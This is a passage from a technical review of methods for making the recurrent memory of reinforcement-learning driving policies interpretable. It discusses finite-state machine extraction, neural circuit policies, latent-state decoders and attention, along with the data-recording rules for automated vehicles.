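Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify it without removing decision points. They replace each series of states without branches with a single arrow labelled with its length, and merge multiple transitions between the same two states into one. For each decision point, they compute integrated gradients between two observations that lead to different branches, using one as the baseline for the other. The resulting map highlights the differences that determine the branch.

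They also remove branches one at a time and keep each removal if the score stays within a set tolerance. In one Pong machine, the simplified graph had a single decision point, which the policy reached once per round. The ball starts in a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the policy played a different loop of actions for each. Removing the extra branches did not lower the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point this way, leaving fixed lists of actions that scored just as well.

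A driving policy could similarly branch on the colour of a parked van and then brake equally well on either branch. An attribution map would highlight the colour, so an engineer might mistake it for a reason to brake. Removing a branch would show that the colour didn't matter to the driving, but it couldn't rule out that the original policy used the colour, because the test changes the policy.

The method revealed less in less predictable tasks. For Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, the machines had about 1,400 states, and pruning left 184 or 230 decision points, depending on bottleneck size. Minimisation reduced one of these machines to 19 states, but its score fell from 205 to 147, so the small machine no longer behaved like the large one. In versions of the Atari games with random events, most states appeared in only one episode. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either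 their method is inadequate or the policies store many separate patterns and use whichever is closest to the current situation. City traffic is more like these tasks than like deterministic Pong.

### Does the machine describe the original policy?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* classifies both methods as surrogate models, which explain a policy through a second policy that imitates it. The machine is then a new agent, and findings about it may not hold for the original. Koul and colleagues point out that they insert the bottlenecks into the original network, whereas earlier methods built a separate approximation. This keeps the machine closer to the original, but fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and the minimised table no longer contains the network.

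Two policies can both win at Pong with different moves, so equal scores do not answer the objection. A better measure is to feed the same recorded observations to the original policy and the machine, and count how often they choose the same action. But a high agreement rate can hide errors in rare situations that require memory. Suppose a recording has 10,000 time steps and a cyclist is hidden in 100 of them. A machine with no state for hidden cyclists could agree with the original policy in 99% of all steps, yet choose a different action in all 100 steps where the cyclist is hidden. An evaluation should therefore report agreement separately for situations that require memory.

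Even if the finite-state machine and the original policy choose identical actions, their memories may not work alike. An engineer could test this by taking two moments that the machine assigns to the same state and swapping the policy's memory vectors between them. If the state captures everything relevant, the policy should act as it did before the swap. If the policy now fails to brake for a hidden cyclist, the machine has merged two memories that affect the policy's actions differently.

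Using the machine in place of the policy also avoids the objection. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained LSTM policies with PPO on planning problems whose rules were fully known, and extracted small controllers from them. A verification program calculated exactly how well each controller would perform. In one problem with 314,000 possible situations, the LSTM policy reached its goal with a probability of about 0.85, compared with 0.84 for a controller with three memory states. In the largest problem, which involved drones and had 520,000 situations, the figures were 0.61 and 0.58. The results calculated for a controller are guaranteed even if it works differently from the LSTM.

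Hudák and colleagues replaced the quantised bottleneck with a network that picks one of a fixed number of states, because the number of codes in a bottleneck grows exponentially with its number of units. Their controllers lost more performance when a single policy had to work in many versions of an environment. In one such problem, the loss disappeared when the team let the extracted network keep a continuous memory, so the policy had evidently stored more than a few states could hold.

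### Learning a small set of states during training

Instead of extracting states afterwards, a programmer can make the network learn them in training. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, give the network k learnable vectors s_1 to s_k, called centroids. At each step, the network computes its usual output u_t and compares it with every centroid. It then replaces the output with a weighted average of the centroids:

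$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_t\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{u_t\cdot s_j/\tau}}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i s_i$$

When the temperature τ is low, nearly all the weight goes to one centroid. For example, suppose a memory of one number has centroids at 1 and −1 and a temperature of 0.25. If the value has drifted from 1 to 0.9, this step returns it to about 0.998. The centroids act as attractors, so small errors do not accumulate.

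Wang and colleagues prove that the memory of a network without a separate cell state, such as a GRU, becomes equivalent to a finite-state machine as the temperature approaches zero. They tested this on five of the seven string rules that Koul and colleagues had used, leaving out two that an ordinary GRU did not learn within an hour. Each network had 50 centroids but used only as many as the rule required, and all the extracted machines were correct.

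In an LSTM, only the hidden state passes through the centroids, so the cell state can still hold continuous values. These values are useful for checking whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing one, because a machine with a fixed number of states can count open brackets only up to a fixed depth. Wang and colleagues trained LSTMs on labelled strings with up to five levels of nesting and tested them on deeper ones. The table gives the error rates after training on about 22,000 strings. The version in the last column also has peephole connections from the cell state to the gates.

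| Test strings | Ordinary LSTM | With centroids | With centroids and peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1–10, up to 100 symbols | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Depth 10–20, up to 100 symbols | 33.4% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| Depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

Centroids alone helped little. The bracket test did not include an ordinary LSTM with peepholes, but a similar test on palindromes did. For strings of up to 100 symbols, peepholes alone gave an error rate of 28.4%, and peepholes with centroids gave 10.5%. The improvement therefore seems to require both peepholes and centroids.

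Wang and colleagues also plotted the memories while the networks read one bracket string. The ordinary LSTM kept its count mainly in the hidden state, and the values drifted as the string went on. In the network with centroids and peepholes, the hidden state switched between an accepting state and a rejecting state. One value in the cell state tracked the number of open brackets without visible drift.

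A driving agent's memory could have a similar division, with one state for "cyclist hidden" and one number for the time since the cyclist was last in view. However, the hidden state is a blend of centroids unless the temperature is very low. On a harder task, recognising handwritten digits one pixel at a time, the blended version had an error rate of 0.8%. Versions that approximated choosing a single centroid had error rates of 4.1% and 6.7%, both higher than the ordinary LSTM's 2.3%.

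### Speed, distance and time

The three-state machine at the start of this section always slows down in the same way for a hidden cyclist. A real car must adjust its braking to its speed, its distance from the van and the time since it last detected the cyclist. In a Moore machine, the state alone determines the action, so each combination needs its own state. With only ten bands for each quantity, one hidden cyclist requires 1,000 states. If there are three vans, each has 101 possibilities, which are the 100 combinations of distance and time for a hidden cyclist and the case where nobody is behind the van. With ten bands of speed, that makes 10 × 101³, or about 10 million states.

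Timing the bands is also a problem. Suppose each band lasts half a second, or five time steps. The machine needs five states per band to count the steps and leave after exactly five. It could instead move on with a probability of one fifth at each step. Passing through ten bands would then take five seconds on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds.

A Mealy machine needs fewer states because its action depends on both the state and the current observation. Speed and the distance from the van are visible, so the memory only has to store facts about the cyclist. But this moves much of the complexity into the observations. The controllers of Hudák and colleagues are Mealy machines. In their problem with 314,000 situations, three states and 158,000 possible observations make 474,000 combinations, each with its own action in the table. A computer can verify this table, but it is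 too large for a person to read.

In continuous control, the extracted machine can be too large to interpret. Lu and Liu (2019), in *A2*, applied quantised bottlenecks to a GRU policy trained by reinforcement learning to hold a simulated underwater platform in place. The water pushed harder than the thrusters could, so the policy had to infer the pattern of the disturbance from its history. In 400 episodes, the quantised policy visited 16,931 memory states and received 15,619 distinct observations. Minimisation reduced these to 114 states and 2,047 observations, but Lu and Liu still found the result nearly impossible to interpret. Quantisation also reduced the reward by about 12%.

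Lu and Liu then kept only the states that appeared in at least 17 of 20 episodes. Six remained, the starting state and five that corresponded to full thrust in different directions. In 14 episodes, the policy settled into a cycle among some of these five. This gives a readable outline of the strategy, but keeping only common states is risky in driving, because it would remove a state for a hidden cyclist that might appear in one episode out of a hundred.

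No one seems to have published a finite-state machine extracted from a recurrent driving policy. With an LSTM, the bottleneck would have to quantise both the hidden state and the cell state, because an unquantised part could carry information that the table leaves out. The closest example is a car-parking policy by Inala and colleagues (2020), described in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025). Instead of a grid of states, the policy uses conditions on continuous quantities to switch between a few modes. These quantities are the distances to the cars in front and behind, and the car's own position and angle. However, the policy was learned directly in this form, so its modes do not explain an existing network's memory.

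Other systems combine discrete modes with continuous control. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a legged robot to ride a skateboard. The network learned without labels to divide the motion into modes, and coloured lights on the real robot showed which mode was active. The part of the network that chose the movements also received continuous features of the recent past, so the lights showed only part of the information it used.

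Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, extracted a Mealy machine from recordings of robot arms handling objects. Each transition supplies the average of its recorded actions as a rough action, and a second network corrects it using the camera image. When the team extracted the machine from a policy that inserts a peg into a hole, the combination succeeded in 85.6% of attempts, compared with 86.7% for the original policy. One machine for stacking Lego bricks returned to an alignment phase when the brick did not fit, which gives a readable explanation of the robot's repeated attempts.

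However, the correction can account for much of the behaviour. In the peg task, the machine from the original policy often produced rough actions that were far from the correct ones, which Pan and colleagues regard as a sign that it had not memorised particular recordings. Where a machine had two possible next phases, the correcting network's action helped determine which came next. In a car with this design, the machine might show that the policy was in a "cyclist hidden" phase, while the correcting network determined whether the car braked gently, braked hard or drove on.

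## Memories designed to be readable

Designers can also make a memory readable from the start, as Arras and colleagues tried to do when they redesigned the LSTM for attribution. Other designs reduce the network to a few neurons, train the memory to produce an image of the road, arrange it like a map, express it in words, or store past observations directly. Each makes something easier to inspect, but the policy does not always use what a person can inspect.

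### A worm's circuit that parks a robot

Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, took the wiring of their policy from a small circuit in the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. This circuit controls a reflex that moves the worm forward or backward when someone taps its dish. Touch sensors feed a few intermediate neurons. Two of these, the command neurons AVA and AVB, compete to drive the worm backward or forward. Lechner and colleagues kept the wiring and trained the properties of the neurons and their connections for new tasks.

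Each neuron stores one number, its voltage v, which changes continuously:

$$C\,\frac{dv}{dt} = G\,(V_{\text{leak}} - v) + \sum_j g_j\,(E_j - v), \qquad g_j = \frac{w_j}{1+e^{-s_j(v_j-\mu)}}$$

The leak G pulls the voltage toward a resting value V_leak. Each synapse j opens when the sending neuron's voltage v_j rises past the threshold μ. It then pulls v toward E_j, which is 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse and −90 millivolts for an inhibitory one. The capacitance C determines how slowly the neuron responds. Electrical contacts also connect some neurons and pull their voltages toward each other.

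The equation shows how long a neuron can remember. As long as the synapses stay as they are, the voltage approaches its target with the time constant

$$\tau = \frac{C}{G + \sum_j g_j}$$

so open synapses make the neuron forget faster, much as a low forget gate does in an LSTM. The limits that the team set for the parameters allow time constants of up to 20 seconds when all synapses are closed. A single synapse opened to its maximum cuts this to about a third of a second. At ten steps per second, these values correspond to forget gates of 0.995 and 0.74. In a 256-cell LSTM, every cell can influence every forget gate, but in the worm's circuit an engineer can follow the few connections that lead into a neuron and list everything that could erase its content.

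Training used a random search, which makes random changes to the parameters and keeps those that improve the score. For the parking task, the policy received a start signal and the position and orientation of a wheeled robot, and controlled how fast the robot moved and turned. In the simulator, the reward at each checkpoint's deadline was the negative distance between the robot and the checkpoint. The team then ran the trained circuit on a real robot, which had to drive forward, turn left, drive forward, turn right, drive forward and stop.

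To interpret the circuit, Lechner and colleagues plotted the voltage of each neuron during the manoeuvre. AVB was active when the robot turned left and AVA when it turned right. A third neuron, AVD, had a high voltage in right turns and a low voltage in left turns. The roles of AVA and AVB were expected, because before training the team had connected AVA to the motor neurons for turning right and driving forward, and AVB to those for turning left and driving forward. AVD's role is more informative because the team had not assigned it.

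Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, added a way to measure each neuron's contribution by plotting its activity against that of a motor neuron and counting how often the resulting curve rose or fell. A neuron is a positive contributor if its curve mostly rises and an opponent if it mostly falls. For the motor neuron that turns the robot right, the neurons AVA and AVD were positive contributors, while AVB switched between roles during the run.

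The published rule for assigning these labels is ambiguous. A contribution counts as positive if there are more than half as many rises as falls, and negative if there are more than half as many falls as rises, so a neuron with 60 rises and 40 falls counts as both. The measure is also only a correlation along a single fixed route, so a neuron that just tracks progress along the route could appear to cause a turn. Silencing the neurons one at a time would be a better test. The task is also a weak test of memory, because the robot always receives its position and orientation, which largely determine what it should do next.

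Hasani and colleagues compared the circuit, which has 11 neurons and 28 synapses, with an LSTM of 11 cells and with randomly wired circuits of the same size. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a simulated half-cheetah run. The table gives the average score, with the success rate in brackets.

| Network | Pendulum | Mountain car | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
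| Worm's circuit | 1,169 (90%) | 91.5 (80%) | 2,587 (73%) |
| LSTM | 629 (40%) | 97.5 (100%) | 1,589 (10%) |
| Random circuit | 138 (10%) | 54.0 (50%) | 1,743 (50%) |

The worm's circuit did better than the LSTM on two of the three tasks, but the comparison is probably biased in its favor. Its pendulum average of 1,169 seems to exclude failed attempts, since its average is only 866 in a table elsewhere in the paper that includes them. The wide spread of the LSTM's scores suggests that its average does include failed attempts. The LSTM also had only 11 cells, which makes it far smaller than the ones in driving agents. The comparison covers only performance, so it doesn't show how much easier the worm's circuit is to read than an equally small LSTM.

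### Lane keeping with 19 neurons

The best-known driving version is the neural circuit policy from *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020). A convolutional network reduces the camera image to 32 features, and 19 neurons connected by 253 synapses turn these features into steering commands. The neurons follow the same kind of equation as before. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) describes the circuit as 12 interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron, and the LSTM it is compared with as 64 fully connected cells.

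Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020) reports that the circuit is 970 times sparser than the LSTM, but a simple count gives a smaller ratio. If the LSTM also received 32 features, it had 4 × 64 × 96, or about 24,600, weights, which is 97 times the circuit's number of synapses. Counting parameters narrows the gap further, because each synapse needs several. With four per synapse and three per neuron, as in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, the 2020 circuit would have about 1,070 parameters, roughly a twenty-third of the LSTM's number. The circuit is still small enough for an engineer to draw on one page.

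The circuit learned by imitation, not from reward. The notes accompanying the code, *Neural Circuit Policies*, describe two tests. In the passive test, the networks predicted steering from recordings of public roads. In the active test, they steered a real car on a private track narrower than a public road and without lane markings. No network trained on public roads drove well there, so the team recorded a human driver on the track and trained all the networks for the active test on that data alone.

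The LSTM had the best results in the passive test, but it did not drive properly when the team disturbed its input. Using the readable circuit therefore meant slightly lower accuracy on recordings but more robust driving on the track. This is also a reason not to judge a driving memory by its prediction error, which would have favoured the LSTM.

The team judged readability mostly by visual inspection. It plotted each neuron's activity and time constant along the road, reduced the activity to principal components, and mapped the image regions that influenced the steering. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that one can identify the role of every single cell in any driving decision, and that the network focuses on the kerbside and the horizon. MIT's *These neural networks know what they’re doing* later reported him as saying that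 the team had not quantified this focus. The team did measure how much the maps changed as it added noise to the images, but a stable map can still misidentify what matters to the network.

The study of rules for each unit by Wang, Xiao and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison with an LSTM on both driving and readability. The neural circuit policy drove as well as the LSTM and had about twice its information gap. But by another measure, how much a unit's value varies while one rule applies, the LSTM was the most readable of the six architectures in the pendulum task.

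One reason to prefer the information gap is that it corresponds more closely to the size of the resulting explanations. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared each measure with explanation size, assuming that shorter explanations are easier to understand. In the pendulum task, the rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.51 for the information gap, but between −0.15 and 0.04 for the variation within a rule. The choice of units is harder to defend, because the team read only the command neurons in the neural circuit policy, which lie directly before the motor output, but read the recurrent state in the LSTM. Part of the circuit's advantage may therefore come from the position of its neurons.

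None of this shows that the circuit can hold a readable memory of something out of view. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* argues that lane keeping requires a recurrent network, but recurrence could help by smoothing out noise over a few frames. Remembering a cyclist behind a van would require the network to store a specific fact for seconds. Six command neurons may be enough for one such fact, but they would be too few in traffic with ten hidden road users.

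Later work has not settled the matter. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) tested several replacements for the recurrent layer of a small driving network that chooses steering actions in the game CarRacing. All of them were right about 80% of the time, and the best three were within 0.11 percentage points of each other, so the task is a poor test of which design is better. In *Modeling System Dynamics In Partially Observable*, Stanusoiu (2025) applies the design to reinforcement learning again and uses neurons of this family to summarise past observations and actions for agents with partial information.

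### A memory that draws the road

People can read a larger memory, even if its numbers are unlabelled, when a second network translates it for them. Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a memory for a car in the simulator CARLA. The car drove among 100 other vehicles in a small town with about 6 km of road. Its policy received a camera image and a lidar image, which shows distances measured by a laser scanner and has the planned route drawn in.

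The memory, called the latent state z, has 288 numbers. At each step, a filtering network q updates it from its previous value, the new sensor images x and the last action a. The policy π then chooses an action from the latent state, while a decoder draws a picture m from it:

$$z_{t+1} \sim q(z_{t+1}\mid z_t, x_{t+1}, a_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t\mid z_t), \qquad m_t \sim p(m_t\mid z_t)$$

The picture is a 64-by-64-pixel view from above, showing the drivable area, lane markings, planned route, other road users and the car itself. During training, the simulator supplies the correct picture. After training, the decoder draws it from the latent state alone.

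Training maximises, at each step,

$$\log p(x_t\mid z_t) + \log p(m_t\mid z_t) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_t,a_{t-1})\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)$$

The first two terms favour a latent state from which the decoders can rebuild the sensor images and the picture. D_KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, here the one for the latent state inferred with the new images and the one a network predicted without them, so the memory also has to learn how traffic moves. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the policy on the latent state at the same time.

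The prediction network makes the design promising for tracking hidden road users. In an example on Chen and colleagues' project page, the model received sensor images for only three time steps, then updated its latent state without new ones. The images it generated for the following steps still placed the surrounding vehicles correctly. A memory of a cyclist behind a van would have to work the same way, updating the cyclist's estimated position while the sensors detect nothing.

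Over 10,000 frames, the colour values in the drawn pictures differed from the correct ones by 0.032 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues regard this as highly accurate, but missing small objects barely changes the average. Suppose the decoder leaves out a cyclist who covers four pixels, making one of the three colour values in each pixel completely wrong. This adds 4/12,288, or about 0.0003, to the picture's error, which is about a hundredth of the reported average. A better measure would be the share of hidden road users that the pictures include.

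The new design's performance is hard to compare with that of an LSTM. Chen and colleagues tested four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with an LSTM memory, and these hardly learned to drive. But the LSTM had only 40 cells, while the latent state had 288 numbers, and it learned from reward alone, while the latent state also learned from rebuilding images. A variant of the new design without the picture also did much better than the LSTM agents, so the picture cannot be the only reason for the advantage. The main drawback of the design is that every training frame needs a correct picture. A simulator can supply these automatically, but recordings of real traffic would need labels.

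### Does the policy use what the picture shows?

The policy receives the latent state, not the picture that the decoder produces from it. As with a probe, the decoder may use information that the policy ignores, so the picture could correctly show a cyclist even though the policy braked for some other reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no insight into how the policy makes decisions.

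They do use the picture to interpret crashes. In one case, the car hit another vehicle at an intersection, and the picture did not include that vehicle. In another, a vehicle was partly in the car's lane, but the picture showed it in its own lane. These errors do not establish that the car crashed because its memory was wrong. The first vehicle was also barely visible in the low-resolution camera image. Poor input could have caused the error in the picture and the bad decision separately, even if the policy used none of the numbers used to produce the picture.

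An intervention like the ones in Sokoban could answer the question. An engineer could change the latent state so that a cyclist disappeared from the picture but the rest stayed the same, then check whether the car still slowed down. As a control, the engineer would make changes of the same size to the latent state that left the picture unchanged. If those changes affected the driving just as much, the policy would be using information that the picture does not show.

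The correct pictures used in training also limit what the decoder can show. If they leave out everything the sensors cannot detect, the decoder learns to leave it out too, even when the latent state retains it. An engineer would then see an empty road behind the van and wrongly conclude that the latent state no longer held the cyclist.

A stricter design would give the policy only the picture. The policy could then use only what a person could also see, although it could still ignore parts of the picture. Chen and colleagues tested a similar variant, in which the correct picture replaces the sensor images as input. This makes the input readable, but the policy still acts on a latent state of 288 numbers that summarises earlier pictures. Drawing the memory itself and passing only that drawing to the policy would fix this, but the policy would lose whatever the drawing cannot show, such as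 the probability that the cyclist is still there.

### A map or a list of words

A memory can also be laid out spatially, with its contents stored at distinct places. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving with Spatial Memory and Attention in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), published in IEEE Access, describes a spatial memory that an agent reads through attention, a learned weighting of the places. In Atari games and several driving environments, agents with this memory outperformed agents with ordinary convolutional or recurrent networks. The trained agents also distributed their attention in recurring patterns that the researchers could interpret. A person can therefore inspect where the agent reads, but each place holds an unlabeled vector, and an engineer would need a probe to interpret it.

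A spatial layout does not always improve performance. Duarte, Lau and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM with a ConvLSTM in two Atari games in *LSTM, ConvLSTM, MDN-RNN and GridLSTM Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three agents of each kind by reinforcement learning and let each play 100 games. The ConvLSTM scored higher in River Raid, where the player steers along narrow waterways, but the LSTM scored higher in Chopper Command, where the player shoots down aircraft. The two memories had similar numbers of trainable parameters, but the ConvLSTM's grid of 8 by 5 places with 64 values each holds 2,560 numbers, while the LSTM holds 256. A person inspecting the ConvLSTM therefore gets locations but has ten times as many numbers to interpret.

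*Semantic HELM* (Paischer et al., 2023) describes past observations in human language, which people can read without a probe. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to find words that fit each observation. A pretrained language model processes these words in order, and its internal state serves as the policy's memory. On a recognition task that depends on remembering earlier images, the agent learned about a hundred times faster than agents using previous methods. On tasks that need no memory, it mostly matched strong alternatives.

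The words restrict what the memory can hold more than the picture in CARLA does. The language model receives only the words, so if "bicycle" or something similar never appears in the list, the memory cannot contain the cyclist. An engineer investigating a crash could discover the omission by reading the list. Finding the word there would not show that the policy used it, because the policy takes the language model's internal state as input, a vector like any other, and may not respond to the part that "bicycle" affected.

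Errors in matching images to words would enter the memory directly. If CLIP matched the cyclist to "pedestrian", the policy might act as if the cyclist were moving at walking speed. A person could notice this error, which is much harder in an LSTM. A more basic problem for driving is that a few words per image give little information about distance and speed. "Van, bicycle, street" could describe a cyclist two metres behind the van or thirty metres away. The system could store distances and speeds as words too, but it would then need a detector to measure them, and it would be closer to a written log of tracked objects than to a learned memory.

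### Keeping the observations themselves

An LSTM has to decide at once what to keep of an observation, because it discards the rest. A policy can avoid this by storing the observations, or compressed versions of them, and choosing among them later. The usual way of reading such a store is attention. The current situation produces a query vector q, and every stored observation j has a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The policy receives a weighted average of the values:

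$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

where d is the length of the key vectors. Suppose the car is beside the van, and three stored frames show a cyclist, an empty road and a parked car. If the scaled matches between query and keys are 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. The output then consists mainly of the value from the cyclist's frame, and an engineer can open that frame and look at it.

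Unlike the content of an LSTM cell, a stored observation does not fade or drift, and an engineer can tell how old it is. But the store has a fixed size. If it holds 50 observations and receives ten per second, the frame showing the cyclist is gone after five seconds. Keeping an hour would take 36,000 observations, and the policy would have to compare its query with all of them at every step.

Some current driving agents already have a very short store of this kind. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning on recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Their input is 280 vectors, called tokens. Forty describe the eight nearest road users at five time steps each, and others describe the car itself, the road, the traffic lights and the route. The agents read all the tokens through attention, using sixteen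 learned queries. At ten steps per second, five consecutive steps cover less than half a second, which is enough to estimate a speed but not to remember someone who has gone behind a van.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues added up the attention weights of all tokens of one kind before analysing them. Their results therefore show how much attention went to other road users, but not whether it went to their current or earlier positions. Adding up the same weights by time step would show how much the agents rely on the older steps, without any new training.

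### Whether attention weights explain a decision

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights are an explanation, although the weights look like one because they are percentages that add up to 100. According to Benabdelouahad and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the weights can be informative when researchers validate them properly.

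The attention equation shows how both can be right. Suppose the policy puts a weight of 0.8 on a frame with a parked van and 0.2 on a frame with a cyclist. If the van's value vector adds 0.1 to the braking score per unit of weight and the cyclist's adds 2, the van's frame contributes 0.08 and the cyclist's contributes 0.40. The cyclist's frame supplies five sixths of the score although it has a fifth of the attention. If two frames have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other changes the attention map without changing the action.

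Still, the weights are part of the computation, and a value with a weight of zero contributes nothing through that layer. An engineer can test them, for example by setting the weight of the cyclist's frame to zero and checking whether the car still brakes. This is easier than testing an LSTM cell because the engineer knows which observation the test removes. But many networks mix information across tokens or time steps before the attention layer. If an LSTM has processed the frames in order, the vector stored for the van's frame may already contain information about the cyclist, so a high weight on it would not mean that the van mattered.

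Several studies apply attention only to the present. In *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, Wan, Li and Kusari (2024) added attention to a PPO agent that drives on a simulated motorway. The agent receives the current positions and speeds of its own car and six neighbours. One set of attention weights followed the positions of the neighbouring vehicles, and another concentrated on the vehicle ahead. The weights also changed when the car switched from driving straight to changing lanes. They show which vehicles the agent looks at, but the agent has no memory, so it retains nothing about a vehicle that is no longer in its input.

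An agent can have both attention and a memory without the attention weights showing what the memory holds. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott and colleagues, 2019) describes agents in which an LSTM produces the queries that determine where in the current image the agent looks. Duarte and colleagues note that the image-processing part of the network also contains a ConvLSTM. An attention map shows which regions the agent selected, but the reason for selecting them may lie in the LSTM's state, which is as hard to read as before. If a driving agent of this kind looked at the rear edge of the van, it might be because it remembered the cyclist or because it looks at the edge of every van.

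Chien and colleagues' method could distinguish between histories with and without a cyclist if it were applied to the same images of the van after each. A difference in attention would show that the memory affects where the agent looks, but not what else the memory stores. A policy could also remember the cyclist without changing where it looks.

Attention also depends on the reward. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three agents with the same architecture, training data and starting seed but different rewards. The basic reward consisted only of penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal reward added an incentive to make progress along the route. The complete reward also covered comfort and speeding, and added a penalty that grew as the predicted time to a collision fell below 1.5 seconds. The route received 7% of attention with the basic reward, 34%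 with the minimal reward and 16% with the complete reward. Other road users received 4.2% with the minimal reward and 5.6% with the complete reward.

These differences are plausible, since an agent that isn't rewarded for following a route has little use for the route. However, the results come from only one trained agent per reward, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the variation. The figures for the basic reward also come from only three scenarios, compared with 50 for each of the other rewards.

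The team also found that attention to other road users rose with the risk of a collision. For the agent with the complete reward, the correlation averaged 0.29 within single scenarios but was only 0.09 when the team pooled the time steps of all scenarios, because scenarios differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. The same problem could affect any search for memory cells that pools recordings of many drives. In the 16 scenarios that the team selected for having a correlation above 0.3, attention to other road users increased by 77% when the risk was high, but a large increase was to be expected given how they were selected.

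Attending more to other road users did not make the agent safer in this sample. With the complete reward, 8 of the 50 test drives ended early because the car collided or left the road. With the minimal reward, none did, although that agent attended less to other road users throughout.

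## What an explainable memory would have to provide in a driving agent

How readable a driving agent's memory has to be depends on who needs the explanation. A developer whose policy hits cyclists hidden from view can rerun the scene in a simulator, change the memory and watch what happens. A crash investigator has only one event and whatever data the car saved. An approval authority has to judge how a type of car will behave on roads it has not yet driven, largely from the manufacturer's evidence. A monitor in the car has a fraction of a second to detect a problem, and may only need to produce a warning.

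These users can also tolerate different errors. If a probe misses one hidden cyclist in ten, a developer can still use it to find a fault that recurs in hundreds of simulated runs. An investigator has only one crash to examine, and the probe may have missed the cyclist in it.

### What the rules require a car to record

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They are not yet in force. According to a United Nations notification of 30 July (2026), draft Regulation 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

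Cars will need a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the system records time-stamped events, such as switching the automated driving on or off, and more detailed data around a trigger such as a collision, including the car's motion and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal to require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a proposal concerning "detected objects" from the European Commission and three governments.

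None of these items is a network's internal memory. A list of detected objects would come closest, but a cyclist would disappear from the list once a van blocked the view.

An investigator could not reliably reconstruct the memory from the images either. To replay the seven seconds of images before a crash, the investigator would have to start a copy of the policy from a memory state that the images do not supply. With a forget gate of 0.98 and ten steps per second, a cell still holds 24% of its starting content at the end of the seven seconds. Saving the missing state would take little storage, but interpreting it is hard. The cell state and hidden state of a 256-cell LSTM take up about 2 kilobytes, so saving both at every step would fill about 74 megabytes per hour.

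The original text of the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, lists 17 kinds of event to record, including collisions, system failures, emergency operation and some lane changes. For each event, the car saves a flag, the date, time and position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. If a car slows gently for a hidden cyclist and nothing else happens, none of the 17 events occurs.

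The regulation also requires the manufacturer to list all input variables and explain how each one affects the system's behaviour. This is difficult for a recurrent policy, because the same view of a van can have different effects depending on what the memory holds. In practice, a general description would probably be enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March and, among other changes, added specifications for automated valet parking.

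According to TRL, a British transport research organisation, DSSAD records can establish whether the automated system was in control, what happened and how the system responded. An investigator would still have to work out why it responded that way. Regulators have started to discuss this problem. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan presented a paper on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. The paper lists limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of accidents as problems, and proposes discussing whether such systems need their own requirements. Work on the DSSAD rules will also continue. GlobalAutoRegs gives October 2027 as the milestone for proposed amendments and October 2028 as the final milestone.

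### Eight requirements and their tests

There is no official standard for an explainable memory, but the failures of existing methods suggest eight requirements. Some already have examples to follow in other work, and the rest are inferences.

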